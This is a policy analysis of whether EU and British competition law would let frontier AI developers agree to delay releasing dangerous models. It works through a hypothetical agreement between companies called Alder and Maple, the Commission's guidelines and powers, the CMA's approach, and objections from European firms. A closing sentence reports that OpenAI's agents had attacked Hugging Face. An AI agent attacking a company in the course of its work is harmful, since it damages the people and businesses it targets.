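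Under the Commission's guidelines, an agreement must benefit the customers it harms at least as much as it harms them, and benefits to other people do not count. The delay therefore fails the test, and would pass only if the chance of an attack were at least about 17 percent. The rule works well for ordinary products, but makes it hard to justify an agreement that mainly protects people other than the affected customers.

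**The companies could not get the benefit in a less restrictive way.** The Commission would ask why each company could not wait on its own. Alder could reply that it would lose customers to Maple, and the guidelines accept this kind of argument for environmental agreements. The Commission might then ask whether one month would be enough, or whether the companies could release the models without the dangerous feature.

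The AI Act makes this condition harder to meet. Constantin notes that since August 2025 it has required makers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. If the Act already prevents Alder and Maple from releasing the models in this state, they do not need an agreement, because Alder could ask the AI Office to enforce the Act against Maple.

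**Competition survives.** This condition is easy to meet if three other strong developers carry on as before. If every leading company joins the delay, the companies would have to show that they still compete on price or service. Under the guidelines, a short restriction with no lasting effect on competition is easier to justify. Alder and Maple could point to their three-month limit, but an open-ended cap on model capabilities would be much harder to defend.

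Alder and Maple would probably lose on the second or third condition. A greater danger would help them meet the second, because their customers would gain more from the delay. But it would also give the AI Office a stronger reason to act, which would make the agreement less necessary.

### Why companies cannot apply for an exemption

Until 2004, companies could notify the Commission of an agreement and ask for an individual exemption, which only the Commission could grant. It received tens of thousands of notifications in the first few years of this system, most of them about harmless agreements, and never had enough staff to deal with them properly.

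Regulation 1/2003 ended this system in May 2004. An agreement that meets the four conditions is now legal without anyone's approval, and companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet them. If they get it wrong, a competition authority can fine them and customers can sue. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei asked the US government for a waiver that the European Commission no longer grants, and that nobody had asked the Commission for one.

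Companies can still ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new legal question. The Commission can refuse, and its answer does not bind judges, but it can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2020 it sent makers of generic medicines a letter that allowed them to coordinate supplies for COVID-19 patients, as long as they did not discuss prices. The Commission could use a similar letter to explain how AI companies can warn each other about a dangerous flaw.

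The Commission's other option is to decide formally, under Article 10 of the regulation, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. National courts cannot contradict such a decision, so it would protect companies from most private lawsuits in the EU. Companies can suggest a decision but have no right to apply for one, because the Commission acts on its own initiative and only where the EU's public interest requires it. The Commission appears never to have used this power.

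An Article 10 decision would be the strongest support von der Leyen's Commission could give to an agreed delay. To adopt one, the commissioners would have to find that the delay does not restrict competition or that it meets the four conditions. Thinking a slowdown wise would not be enough, and the EU courts could overturn the decision. DG COMP would normally prepare the decision. Regulation 1/2003 requires the Commission to consult national competition authorities but not the AI Office, which would know more about whether the delay was necessary.

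EU legislators have less freedom than Congress to create an exemption. Congress can make exceptions to the Sherman Act, but Article 101 is part of a treaty that ordinary EU laws cannot override. Legislators could instead require the delay by law, because companies do not break Article 101 if the law leaves them no choice.

### The safe harbour for sustainability standards

The Commission can also describe in advance what kinds of agreement it considers harmless. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards, such as a promise to use less plastic packaging. Constantin describes it as the only safe harbour the Commission has written for competitors' standards since it stopped granting exemptions.

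A sustainability standard has to meet six conditions to qualify for the safe harbour. The table applies them to two of Alder and Maple's plans, as if the safe harbour also covered AI safety.

| Condition | A shared test for weapons risks | A three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any interested competitor can help write the standard | Yes, if Alder and Maple let them | Possible |
| Companies are free not to take part | Yes | Yes |
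| Participants can set themselves stricter standards | Yes, by running more tests | Yes, by waiting longer |
| Companies exchange only the sensitive information they need | Yes, with care | Difficult, because they have to discuss launch dates |
| Outsiders can use the standard on fair terms | Yes, if the companies publish the test | Yes, but it would not help them much |
| The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or participants have no more than 20 percent of the market | Probably | Probably not, because customers have to use older models and the leaders' share is too large |

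The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure. A lawyer could argue that this definition already covers a test of whether a model can attack power grids, but a cautious company would not rely on that argument.

DG COMP could write a similar safe harbour for AI safety without new legislation. The AI Office could advise on which tests are worth sharing and which technical details companies need to exchange. The safe harbour would help with common tests and incident reports, where companies' lawyers may be more cautious than the law requires. It would do little for a slowdown. An agreement outside the safe harbour can still be legal, but the companies would have to prove that it meets the four conditions.

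### What British law allows

Like EU law, Britain's Competition Act 1998 prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its exception has almost the same four conditions. Companies have had to assess their own agreements since 2004, as in the EU.

The main difference is how the CMA counts benefits. In its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, the CMA said it would count benefits to everyone in Britain if an agreement helps to fight climate change, because climate change is an exceptional threat. If it applied this approach to Alder and Maple, and the figures in the EU example were British, the delay would pass the second condition, because €400 million is more than €150 million. The argument for doing so would be similar, since a large cyberattack could also hurt many people who never bought the product. But the CMA limited this approach to climate change and uses a stricter one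 even for other environmental benefits.

The CMA also lets companies discuss planned environmental agreements with it. If it raises no concerns and the companies have told it everything relevant, it will not fine them later. The CMA does not appear to have published similar guidance on AI safety, or a position on whether AI companies may agree to slow down.

Britain's business secretary also has a power that the Commission lacks, to exclude an agreement from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Ministers have used this power for defence, including work on warships and nuclear submarines. They used it again in March 2020, when shoppers were emptying supermarket shelves at the start of the pandemic, to let supermarkets share information about stocks and lend each other staff and delivery vehicles. The supermarkets could not share information about costs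 or prices, and had to notify the government of their agreements.

An order for AI companies could follow the same pattern. It could allow a delay of up to three months after a company finds a specific danger, require the companies to notify the government, and bar them from discussing prices. The minister would not have to show that subscribers gain more than they lose. Customers could not sue in Britain under the prohibition while the order applied, but the companies would still be at risk in the EU and the United States.

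The minister would judge both the danger and the harm to competition. The minister could ask the CMA or the AI Security Institute for advice, but the Act does not require it. Parliament could reject the order, but by then the companies might already have begun their delay.

The government could also help companies slow down by working with other countries on testing. Von der Leyen promised closer cooperation on AI safety with Britain and Canada, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). If the Institute and the AI Office compared their results, they could each warn companies about the same flaw, so the companies would have less need to talk to each other.

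### Objections from European companies

Mistral, Europe's best hope of building one of the world's leading models, accused some established companies of using the moment to strengthen their position and push for rules that favour them. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, report that the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, similarly suspected that the leaders wanted to stay ahead by making everyone behind them slow down. Raphael Auphan of the Swiss software company Proton called the proposals "totally self-serving".

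Supporters of pacing can reply that Anthropic wants to restrict only the best models, which would give Mistral more time to catch up. The objection is stronger against a rule that slows every developer equally. Germany's digital ministry called it unrealistic to stop AI development, but Amodei had asked companies only to slow down.

Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs objected more specifically that arbitrary thresholds would discourage open innovation at or near the frontier. Even a limit that applies only to the best models could eventually stop a challenger. If Mistral found a cheaper way to train models and was about to overtake the American companies, the limit would let it match them but not pass them, and they would keep their existing customers. Investors might then be less willing to fund the attempt.

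Other critics were more worried about who would be in charge. Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, argued that companies cannot define what is dangerous, choose their own inspectors and demand an exemption from competition law, and then call the result regulation. Amodei answered that AI is moving faster than laws can be passed, so companies should set standards while governments work on legislation. This argument is stronger in the United States than in the EU, where the AI Act already applies and the AI Office can enforce it.

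Members of the European Parliament disagreed about how much the EU can do. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) quotes sceptics as pointing out that most leading developers are based outside the EU. The EU can make those companies follow its rules when they sell in Europe, but it has less control over models they use only inside their American offices.

Americans also disagree with each other about coordination. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, arguing that companies already have an incentive to train their models safely because they could be liable for the harm those models cause. That incentive is weaker for the disasters Amodei described, since a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

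Some critics of a slowdown accepted other parts of Amodei's plan. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted AI development to speed up, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company. But he supported putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, a step each company can take without an agreement with its competitors.
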